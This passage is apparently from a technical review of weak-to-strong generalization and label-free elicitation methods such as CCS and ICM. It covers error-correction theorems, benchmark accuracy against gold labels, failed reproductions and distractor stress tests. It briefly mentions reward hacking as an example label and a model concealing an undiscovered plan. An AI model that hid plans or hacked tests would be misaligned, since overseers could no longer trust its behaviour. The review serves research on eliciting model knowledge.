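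Burns and colleagues also tested an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term needs no labels, so the improvement had to come from capabilities the student already had.

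A further experiment used linear probes to separate random label errors from systematic ones. Each teacher probe could use only some of the numbers in a model's activations on science questions, while the student probe could use them all. The student could therefore reproduce any mistake the teacher made, and it ended up barely more accurate than the teacher. A student trained on correct labels that had been randomly flipped until they were only as accurate as the teacher's did much better than its labels. When the researchers added random flips to a teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

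Errors that are very easy to copy do the most harm. When Burns and colleagues stated the teacher's answer in every prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it, average recovery on the language benchmarks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. When training included the confidence term, recovery fell from about 80% to under 5%.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teachers are people. The odd mistakes of a smaller network may be hard for a model to predict, but human mistakes appear throughout its pretraining text.

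### Errors the student cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relation between what a student fails to copy and how much it improves. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's scores and the teacher's. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

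The proof is geometric. Each way of scoring the inputs is a point, and the student can reach only some of these points. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the teacher. If the correct scores are also reachable, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the correct scores meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

Suppose each input has two independent features, r and w, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent r and the correct score, but w is unrelated to anything it can represent. If the teacher's score is the correct score plus 2w + r, the teacher's mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. A student trained on these scores drops 2w and keeps r, so its error is 1. If the teacher's mistake is w + 2r instead, the teacher's error is still 5, but the student's is 4.

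| Teacher's mistake | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2w + r | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| w + 2r | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A developer can measure the misfit without gold labels, and so can use the theorem to calculate how much a student has improved, but not how much error is left. If the teacher's mistake were 2w + 10r, the misfit would still be 4, but the student's error would be 100.

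The theorem assumes that the student can represent the correct scores. Li and Cai's two worlds, in which unlabelled data could not show whether training would help, violate this assumption because their student could not represent part of the correct score. If the student can only come within an error of ε, the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to √ε, which shrinks slowly as ε falls. Charikar and colleagues also assume squared error and that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when a developer trains only the last linear layer of a network.

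Later work relaxed these assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a convex set and for a student that can represent the truth. Its inequality has a leftover term, which disappears when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Averaging removes errors that vary from one teacher to another, such as those due to an unlucky training sample, but an error that every such teacher makes would remain.

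### Errors surrounded by correct labels

A student may also fail to copy errors that it could represent, if copying them would force it to make others. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a student that usually gives the same answer to neighbouring examples, such as a film review and its paraphrases. If one review has the wrong label and its paraphrases have the right one, a student that copies the error will probably get the paraphrases wrong too, which raises its training loss.

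They call the condition for this expansion. Roughly, any sizeable fraction of the correctly labelled examples in a class must have, among its neighbours, at least c times that fraction of the wrongly labelled ones. Let α be the teacher's error rate in the class and d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. A student that is fully consistent across neighbours then has an error of at most

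d + α(1 − 1.5c).

If α is 20%, a student that corrects every error and changes nothing else has d = 20%. The bound on its error is 40% when c = 0, 25% when c = 0.5 and close to 10% when c is close to 1. The bound guarantees that this student improves on the teacher only when c is above two thirds.

Lang and colleagues tested the condition on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that marked a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", marked it negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on the representations of a pretrained language model. The table gives the results for reviews that the rule labelled, and the student's error is the worst of five runs.

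| Reviews | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

As the bounds had suggested, the student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference. The student also did better than guessing on reviews that the rule had not labelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

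This result is of limited use without gold labels. Measuring c requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and the theorem assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half the examples in each class and that mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The dialect comments violate the second assumption, because most neighbours of a mislabelled comment are in the same dialect and are also mislabelled. Consistency would then spread the error to the few comments that annotators had labelled correctly.

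### When training keeps the bias

The misfit and expansion results both rely on something that stops the student from fitting the teacher's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a case without such a constraint. The strong model answers from a mixture of concepts, such as a desirable and an undesirable persona, and alignment should change the proportions. The weak labels have the right proportions, but the weak model makes errors in expressing each concept. Training on its labels therefore teaches the strong model both the desired persona and the weak model's errors. Mixing in the strong model's original answers brings back some of the undesirable persona. The bias remains however much data the developer adds.

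Somerstep and colleagues also analyse label refinement, in which the strong model sees the weak labels and writes better ones before training. This can greatly reduce the bias, but the strong model usually still gives some weight to the wrong concepts. Another procedure does converge to the right answers. It estimates the concepts separately in the strong and weak models' data, matches them, and then combines the strong model's version of each concept with the proportions found in the weak data. The researchers describe this procedure as idealized and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, an approximate version taught the desired persona without reducing accuracy, while training on weak labels reduced accuracy and refinement taught the persona only partly.

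Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived limits for classification that do not depend on a mixture of concepts. If D is the disagreement between teacher and student that training minimises, and C is a constant, then

teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D.

A student can be much more accurate than its teacher only if the two still disagree substantially, but training tends to reduce that disagreement. A similar limit applies to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On yes-or-no questions, the student's average calibration error can differ from the teacher's by at most √(1 − e^−D), which is about 10 percentage points when D = 0.01. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher will therefore be overconfident too, and its confidence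 scores will not reveal the errors it has inherited.

The upper limit allows the student to do worse than its teacher, and this happened in practice. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on harmlessness judgements from the smallest GPT-2 model, whose accuracy was 90.95%. After enough passes through the data, GPT-2-XL's accuracy fell below that of its teacher.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, explain how a student can correct its teacher's errors and then lose the benefit. Their examples contain easy clues, hard clues or both. The teacher is a linear network that can learn only the easy clues, so its labels for examples with only hard clues are guesses. But it labels the examples with both kinds correctly, and the more flexible student can learn the hard clues from those examples. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, there is an early point in training when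 the student labels every training example correctly, including those the teacher mislabelled.

Further training makes the student fit the wrong labels as well. In a simulation with 20,000 training examples and a teacher that was 85.1% accurate, the student's accuracy rose to nearly 100% and then fell. Oh and colleagues observed this decline but did not prove that it must happen. On altered images of handwritten digits, the student's lead over its teacher fell from 2.4 points with 1,000 training examples to 0.7 points with 2,500. The standard deviations were above one point, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

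The obvious remedy is to stop training early. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also supports this, proving that a student that stops in time can learn the feature it needs for the task without losing others it learned in pretraining. But gold labels help to choose when to stop. On the language benchmarks of Burns and colleagues, stopping at the point that was best by gold labels recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping at the point that was best by weak labels.

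### When a model labels its own data

In methods such as ICM, a model produces labels and then trains on them, so the teacher and the student start as the same network. These theorems mostly concern a separate teacher that learned from gold labels, so applying them to this case is an inference. In the misfit result, training removes the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent. A model can presumably represent its own mistakes. If it fits its own labels exactly, the misfit is zero, and the result does not guarantee any improvement over the teacher.

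*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) provides the closest support. It analyses a teacher and student that use the same features and ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. The best penalty for the teacher is the variance of the noise in its labels times the number of features, divided by the number of labels. With a variance of 1, 1,000 features and 2,000 labels, this is 0.5. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this best value, the student can never do better than the teacher. With a smaller penalty, the teacher fits some of the noise in its gold labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it. A student with the same features can thus reduce random error left over from the teacher's training, but it cannot identify systematic error.

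According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations all assume the student has an advantage over the teacher: greater capacity, different regularization (a penalty such as the one in ridge regression) or early stopping. A model that labels its own data has no capacity advantage, but a developer can still add regularization or stop training early.

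An apparent counterexample comes from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), which found that a student copies errors that lie in the part of its own representation that the teacher's does not cover. If the two representations are identical, there is no such part, and the student should do as well as it would with gold labels. But this is because the teacher learned from gold labels, so with the same representation it would already perform as well as the student could. The same reasoning does not apply to a model that labels data without ever seeing gold labels.

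The inference assumes that the model makes its labels from the same features it later trains on, that it fits those labels closely, and that its errors follow a pattern. Suppose instead that its errors are partly random because it samples its answers. Say it answers correctly four times out of five on 90% of questions, and wrongly four times out of five on the other 10%. Its labels are then wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of questions. If training on these labels leads it to always give its more common answer to each question, its error rate falls by 16 points to 10%, and only systematic errors remain. A second round changes nothing, because the model now gives the same labels every time.

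Discarding doubtful labels before training would not necessarily help with those. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that most earlier methods choose trustworthy labels by the model's confidence, its consistency over repeated answers or its agreement with other models. After the first round of training in the example, the model would be just as consistent on the questions it gets wrong as on the others.

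The assumption about features can also fail, because ICM's search for consistent labels may correct systematic errors before training. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with randomly perturbed ones, which is one way to find out how much the pattern of the remaining errors matters.

### Five predictions

Together with the limits on what unlabelled data can determine, these results suggest when label-free methods should fail.

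1. A method will fail when another feature is more salient than the target. It will produce consistent labels for the wrong feature, and a model trained on them will learn that feature. If the feature is unrelated to the target, accuracy on yes-or-no questions will be near 50%, with no matching drop in confidence.
2. A method will keep any error that all its judges share, and a student that can represent the error will learn it.
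3. Lopsided classes will cause failures that overall accuracy hides. If ten of 1,000 commands are malicious and the labels miss six of them, the labels are still 99.4% accurate. But most of the malicious class now has the wrong label, so Lang and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies, and a student may learn to call all ten safe.
4. Label-free training will not supply a concept that the model lacks. Gold labels can teach a model something new, whereas its own labels can only draw on what it already represents.
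5. More unlabelled data will not rescue a method from systematic errors. It will average out random ones, after which accuracy will level off or even fall.

The prediction about unlabelled data is the least certain. Burns and colleagues reason that a student with unlimited weak labels would imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap, but some mathematical models give more favourable results. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, describe cases in which a student learns at the best possible rate even though its teacher's error does not shrink with more data. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that a student's error can scale as the square of its teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold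 would reduce the student's a hundredfold.

Oliveira and Paquette's student gains from being wider than its teacher and from stopping training at a suitable time, while Wu and colleagues' models use a ridge penalty. A model that labels its own data can use a penalty or stop early, but it has no width advantage because it is its own teacher. The prediction therefore applies to systematic errors that the model can represent and its training does not filter out. It would be wrong if, in such a case, accuracy kept rising towards the gold-label level as the unlabelled set grew.

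## Benchmark comparisons: labels a model generates for itself against human and gold labels

Researchers usually test a label-free method on a benchmark that already has gold labels. They hide the labels from the method, let it label the examples, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on labels. In 2022, the model trained on labels was much more accurate. Burns and colleagues tested CCS with six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets.

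| Method | Labels used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | None | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with the answers balanced 50/50 | None | 67.2% |
| CCS | None | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained on labels | Up to 600 per dataset | 83.7% |

CCS was 4 points more accurate than asking models directly, but using labels added another 12.5 points. CCS was most useful when a model's written answers were wrong. When the researchers began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from UnifiedQA, because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models.

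### How internal coherence maximization works

Wen and colleagues published ICM in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. ICM searches for a set of labels, unlike CCS, which searches for a direction in a model's activations. Each example to be labelled is a claim that the model can mark True or False, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem.

ICM scores a set of labels partly by mutual predictability. It puts the labelled examples in a base model's prompt, leaves one out, and records the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

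P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. P is high when the model can infer each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. But a model can also easily predict labels that are all True. People therefore supply a consistency rule, and ICM subtracts the number of contradictions, I:

U = αP − I

The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

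Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and the same is true of statements 3 and 4. The table below compares four ways of labelling the statements, using invented probabilities and α = 50.

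| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | αP | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 60% | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 30% | −241 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 95% | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The labels False, True, True, False score badly because they favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other. The top two rows have opposite labels throughout, and the CCS loss could not distinguish them. ICM can do so without labels because the claim uses the word "harmless", and the base model has learned what that means, so it assigns the top row a higher probability.

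With these numbers, labelling everything True scores best even though the formula counts two contradictions (it counts each contradictory pair once in each order). Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone leaves many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM instead gives random labels to about eight examples and then repeats four steps:

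1. Pick an example, usually an unlabelled one that shares a consistency rule with an example that already has a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and take the pair with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, so that the change Δ is negative, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T).

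This search method is called simulated annealing. The temperature T starts at 10 and gradually falls, so that early mistakes do not trap the search. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step, and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. It can also return to examples it has already labelled. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, final accuracy fell only moderately. Giving random labels to the whole dataset at the start often trapped the search.

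### Accuracy against gold and human labels

After ICM labelled a training set, Wen and colleagues either put the labelled examples in a prompt or fine-tuned the base model on them, then tested the model on new examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the 70B model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. In Alpaca, the model judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The three training sets each had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. In the author-gender task, the model picks the blog post written by a man.

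| Benchmark | Labels for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gold | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67% |
| TruthfulQA | Gold | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63% |
| Alpaca | Human | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53% |
| Author gender | Gold | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | Not reported |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three benchmarks. On Alpaca, it beat labels from single annotators by 2.5 points. GPT-4o, which was trained with much human feedback, produced worse training labels than ICM on all four tasks, even with a majority vote over ten of its answers.

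The researchers reported CCS results for its best layer and the better of its two signs, which favours CCS. It still trailed ICM by 10 to 28 points.

On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels with the 8B model but came close to them with the 70B model, as one would expect of a method that can only draw on what the model has already learned. Removing the consistency rule made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label.

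### Why ICM's errors do less damage than random ones

Wen and colleagues added random errors to labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. They put both kinds of labels in long prompts for the Llama models, and ICM's labels gave substantially better results every time. This suggests that ICM's results on these benchmarks can't be explained by tolerance of wrong labels alone, since that would have helped both kinds equally.

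This need not contradict the theory that random errors average out while systematic ones remain, because that theory assumes abundant data and a prompt holds few examples, such as 160 for Alpaca. If 20% of labels are randomly flipped, each carries about 36% as much information as a clean label, so 160 of them carry about as much as 58 clean ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. Where ICM labels a false claim as true, the model would probably have labelled it true anyway, and 160 gold labels might not have changed that.

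If this explanation is right, ICM's labels should lose their advantage as the training set grows and the random errors average out. Wen and colleagues compared the labels only with prompts, so they did not test this.

### Simpler methods that do almost as well

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produce its accuracy. They used the same datasets and base models as the original study but replaced the search with much simpler methods.

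The simplest method was a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few examples before the question, here with randomly chosen labels. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a point of its score with gold-labelled prompts. On GSM8K, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, compared with 68% for 16 gold-labelled examples.

Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, but the examples still show the kind of claim and the form of the answer. Much of the gap between an unprompted base model and one with gold labels therefore comes from missing information about the task rather than about the answers.

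A stronger method, bootstrapping, reuses the model's predictions. The model first labels some examples with no help. The researchers put eight of those predictions in a prompt and have the model label more examples, then use the new predictions in longer prompts. They combine this with consistency by marking the model's most confident answer as true and any answer that contradicts it as false.

They also fine-tuned models this way. The model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512 with its updated weights. The table shows how much of the performance gap to gold labels each method closed on the three main benchmarks. For prompting, the gap is between a model given no examples and one given many gold-labelled examples. For fine-tuning, it is between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned on gold labels.

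| Source of labels | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompts with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Neither method optimises mutual predictability directly, though bootstrapping may increase it because each new label depends on earlier ones. Choosing only the most confident predictions for the next prompt helped little after several rounds.

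The author-gender task was an exception. Prompts with random labels did worse there than prompts with no examples, although one round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold labels. The base model scored about 75% without examples (compared with about 65% in the original paper) and only 78% with gold labels, so it could already do most of this task without elicitation.

Part of the original gap may have come from a formatting mistake. The prompts in the ICM code ended with a space, which in Llama's training text usually comes before a number rather than a word. Removing the space slightly improved accuracy for prompts without examples and improved it more for prompts with random labels.

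Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a linear probe based on an idea similar to mutual predictability. It did about as well as CCS, and often nearly as well as a probe trained on labels. This suggests that ICM's large lead over CCS comes more from prompting or fine-tuning the whole model than from its scoring rule.

These results suggest that label-free methods can work on such benchmarks, since several that need little compute come close to gold labels. They also give less reason to use ICM's elaborate search. Shrivastava and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that matching fewer than 3,000 gold labels on datasets like GSM8K or Alpaca is not a demanding test.

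### Larger training sets

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the GSM8K and Alpaca training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 points. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse but did not make the larger dataset more useful. The researchers did not test ICM itself at this size.

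This agrees with the prediction that more unlabelled data will not correct a method's systematic errors. Shrivastava and colleagues offer another explanation, that 30,000 gold labels probably teach the model something new as well as eliciting what it knows. Both explanations predict that label-free accuracy will level off, and the experiment does not show which is right.

More unlabelled data helped at smaller dataset sizes. Wen and colleagues used ICM to train reward models on 512 and on 5,000 pairs of replies, and tested them on RewardBench. Average accuracy rose from 63% to 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 74% to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

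They also compared these models with reward models trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. For both Claude models, 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM gave better results than 512 human labels. Against 5,000 human labels, ICM did slightly better for Haiku but worse for Sonnet, the stronger model. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. A more capable model improves label-free training but can also learn more from good labels.

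### Leaked labels, failed reproductions and cost

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the original TruthfulQA experiments used gold labels in the consistency rule, so the result was not fully label-free. The benchmark lists several answers to each question, and the rule should relate them using only what can be inferred from their wording. Instead, it required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they did not.

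For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its country's government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label. Under the rule, a model that marks London as false because it is a capital must also mark Saint Petersburg as false, even if its confidence in that label is low. For a question with eight answers, the model makes one decision instead of eight.

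Shrivastava and colleagues kept the consistency rule to keep their results comparable, but they warn that it may have inflated both their scores and ICM's. The inflation is probably limited, since ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule. Still, 90.9% should not count as the accuracy of a method with no access to labels.

They also could not reproduce ICM's results with the public code, even though ICM's authors confirmed the settings were right. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, Wen and colleagues had distrusted their own results at first and had rerun the experiments with the labels deleted from the files. One of them also replicated the findings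 with different code and a different base model.

The failed runs show that instability matters more without labels, because there is no way to tell when accuracy has peaked. Someone with gold labels could have stopped the Alpaca search at 75%. Qiu and colleagues had the same problem with a related method, which repeatedly rewrites a small model's answers to 100 GSM8K problems. Early versions sometimes collapsed, so they generated half the answers without reference to the previous round. Average accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Picking the best round of each run would have given 45.9%, but finding that round requires the correct answers.

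ICM also takes a lot of compute. For each new label, the model must reassess every example it has already labelled, so the compute grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 passes through the model, and labelling 2,560 takes at least 3.3 million. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 chips to label 256 examples with the 70B Llama model, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. For larger jobs, including training a Claude assistant, Wen and colleagues used a version that needs less compute, which splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one, and has it relabel the part left out.

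### Moral judgements

Alignment also involves judgements that are harder to check than mathematics answers because people disagree on them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to such judgements with four open-weight base models. On 2,024 everyday cases from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on these labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human ones. This comparison may not be even, though, because the paper describes the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, while ICM used base models.

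Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework. On commonsense morality, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% and that of Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which asked which of two situations was more pleasant, Llama improved only from 52% to 60% and Mistral from 49% to 60%.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that a certain group has, or should have, a certain human right. Base models made errors on 11.97% of statements, chat models on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. The benchmark measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so a method that labelled every statement True would make no errors. ICM tends to give every statement the same label when its consistency rule does not prevent this, so its lower error rate is weak evidence of better moral judgement.

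Norm Bank and ETHICS both use annotators' judgements as the correct answers. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. High accuracy on these benchmarks therefore shows that ICM can recover moral views common in a model's training text, but not that it would be right where the annotators are wrong.

A George Washington University thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), used ICM to label examples of what particular groups prefer. A model prompted with these examples predicted the groups' answers to opinion questions with 81.93% accuracy, compared with 81.03% for gold-labelled examples. On a second dataset, accuracy was 77.37% with ICM labels and 77.97% with gold labels. ICM can therefore recover different groups' values from the same model if the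 task specifies the group.

### A few clean labels or many weak ones

Developers usually have options between a full set of gold labels and none. Mallen and Belrose (2024, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*) asked how best to spend a fixed budget when a gold label costs $1 and a weak label 10 cents. Their weak labels came from a small Qwen model trained on 8,000 gold labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on weak labels, then on gold labels, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The table gives averages over three sets of common-sense and reading questions.

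| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on very small budgets, because the few gold labels they could cover were not enough to train on. Gold labels alone were best on large budgets, and a mixture was best in between. At $257, the 90% weak share meant about 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones, so roughly half the money still went on gold labels. Li and Cai prove a similar result for linear students. Combining weak and clean labels beats any method that uses only the clean ones, provided that clean labels are few relative to the task's complexity and the best mixture of weak labels captures most of the signal.

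Mallen and Belrose also found that adding two examples to each prompt before fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost. Using gold rather than weak labels for those examples made little difference, which agrees with the success of random labels in short prompts, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal.

Larger models needed fewer gold labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 gold labels did not reliably elicit the 8B Llama model's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70B model's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten labels, though OpenAI had already trained it further, which may have helped. If a strong model needs only a handful of gold labels for a familiar concept, a developer who can obtain them gains little by avoiding labels.

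In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe on 500 clean human preference labels for pairs of replies, then used it to assign weak labels to 50,000 more pairs. They then trained the model on the probe's labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

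Another language model compared replies from models trained on the probe's labels with replies from models trained directly on the same 500 preferences. The probe's labels gave better results for all but the smallest of the five models. With Qwen 3 14B, for example, the probe-trained model won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%, and the rest were ties.

Direct training caught up when it had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The noise calculation gives a similar figure. The probe agreed with the human labels 57% to 62% of the time, and if its errors were random, 50,000 such labels would carry as much information as about 1,000 to 2,900 human ones. The two figures may agree partly by luck, because a linear probe's errors are probably not random.

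Asking the models for their preferences, without any human labels, was much less reliable. The two smallest models scored close to chance on three preference datasets. Qwen 3 14B agreed with the existing labels on 90% of pairs in one dataset but only 47% in the dataset used for the comparison above. Human annotators agree with one another about 63% of the time on that dataset, so no method could score very high on it.

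Galatolo and Beloucif also studied preferences from people in many countries. The average activations for preferred and rejected replies differed clearly in base models, but much less or not at all in versions with further training. Training a model on mainstream preferences may therefore make it a worse source of labels for people who do not share those preferences, and a few hundred labels from those people would be especially valuable.

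### What a benchmark with gold labels can measure

Nearly all the successes above involve concepts that pretraining text discusses at length, such as correct arithmetic, common misconceptions, helpfulness and everyday morality. For these concepts, the benchmarks are good evidence that a base model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and that people do not have to label thousands of examples to elicit it. ICM's failure to identify the poem about the sun as the better one is consistent with this, because nothing in the task indicated that preference.

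Even allowing for the leaked labels, ICM mostly rejected the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which is some evidence against the worry that a widespread misconception might be more coherent than the truth. But these misconceptions are well known, and pretraining text contains many corrections of them. A false belief that hardly anyone has corrected would be a harder test, but the people who wrote the gold labels might share it, and a label-free method that repeated their mistake would then get a high score.

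The author-gender task partly avoids this problem. Its gold labels come from what bloggers reported about themselves, so they can be right even where human judges do badly. Developers could build similar tests from any question whose answer becomes known later, such as whether a suspected software vulnerability is real.

Even a test of this kind measures accuracy only on the questions it contains. Applying the result to a task without gold labels assumes that the new concept is as familiar to the model and the new data are as easy. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that their datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, no distracting feature more salient than the truth, and a correct answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues conclude that results from such idealised datasets may be too optimistic. A developer who wants to know whether a model is concealing an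 undiscovered plan has no gold labels for measuring a method's accuracy, and the method's score on GSM8K is little guide to how often it would miss such a plan.

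## Stress tests: planted distractors, lopsided data and unanswerable questions

Benchmarks such as GSM8K lack the complications that theory predicts will make label-free methods fail. In a stress test, researchers add a known complication to data with gold labels, run a method on the altered data without giving it any information about the change, and compare its answers with the gold labels.

The complication is often a distractor, a conspicuous feature unrelated to the right answer. Suppose researchers add one word to a random half of a set of film reviews and another word to the rest. A method that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones might agree with the gold labels on 90% of reviews and match the added words on 50%. If the method separated reviews by the added words instead, it would match those words on nearly every review and agree with the gold labels on 50%. Researchers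 who checked only the gold labels would see that the method had failed, but not that it had picked up the added words.

### Random words and a stranger's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 to see whether their theorem about CCS mattered in practice. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of Google's T5, one of them further trained to follow instructions. Besides CCS, they tested principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, which sorts the differences within contrast pairs into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 different starting points.

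The simplest test added "Banana" to the end of half the film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the other half. On Chinchilla's activations, the label-free methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% on the altered ones. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead. The CCS probes split into two groups, and many of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

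Such an odd feature is unlikely in real data, so the researchers next added a character's opinion. They described Alice in the prompt as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion. One mention was enough for Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, while the instruction-tuned T5 needed several. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the two sentiment words in the text matched, which would give the same scores as tracking Alice's beliefs.

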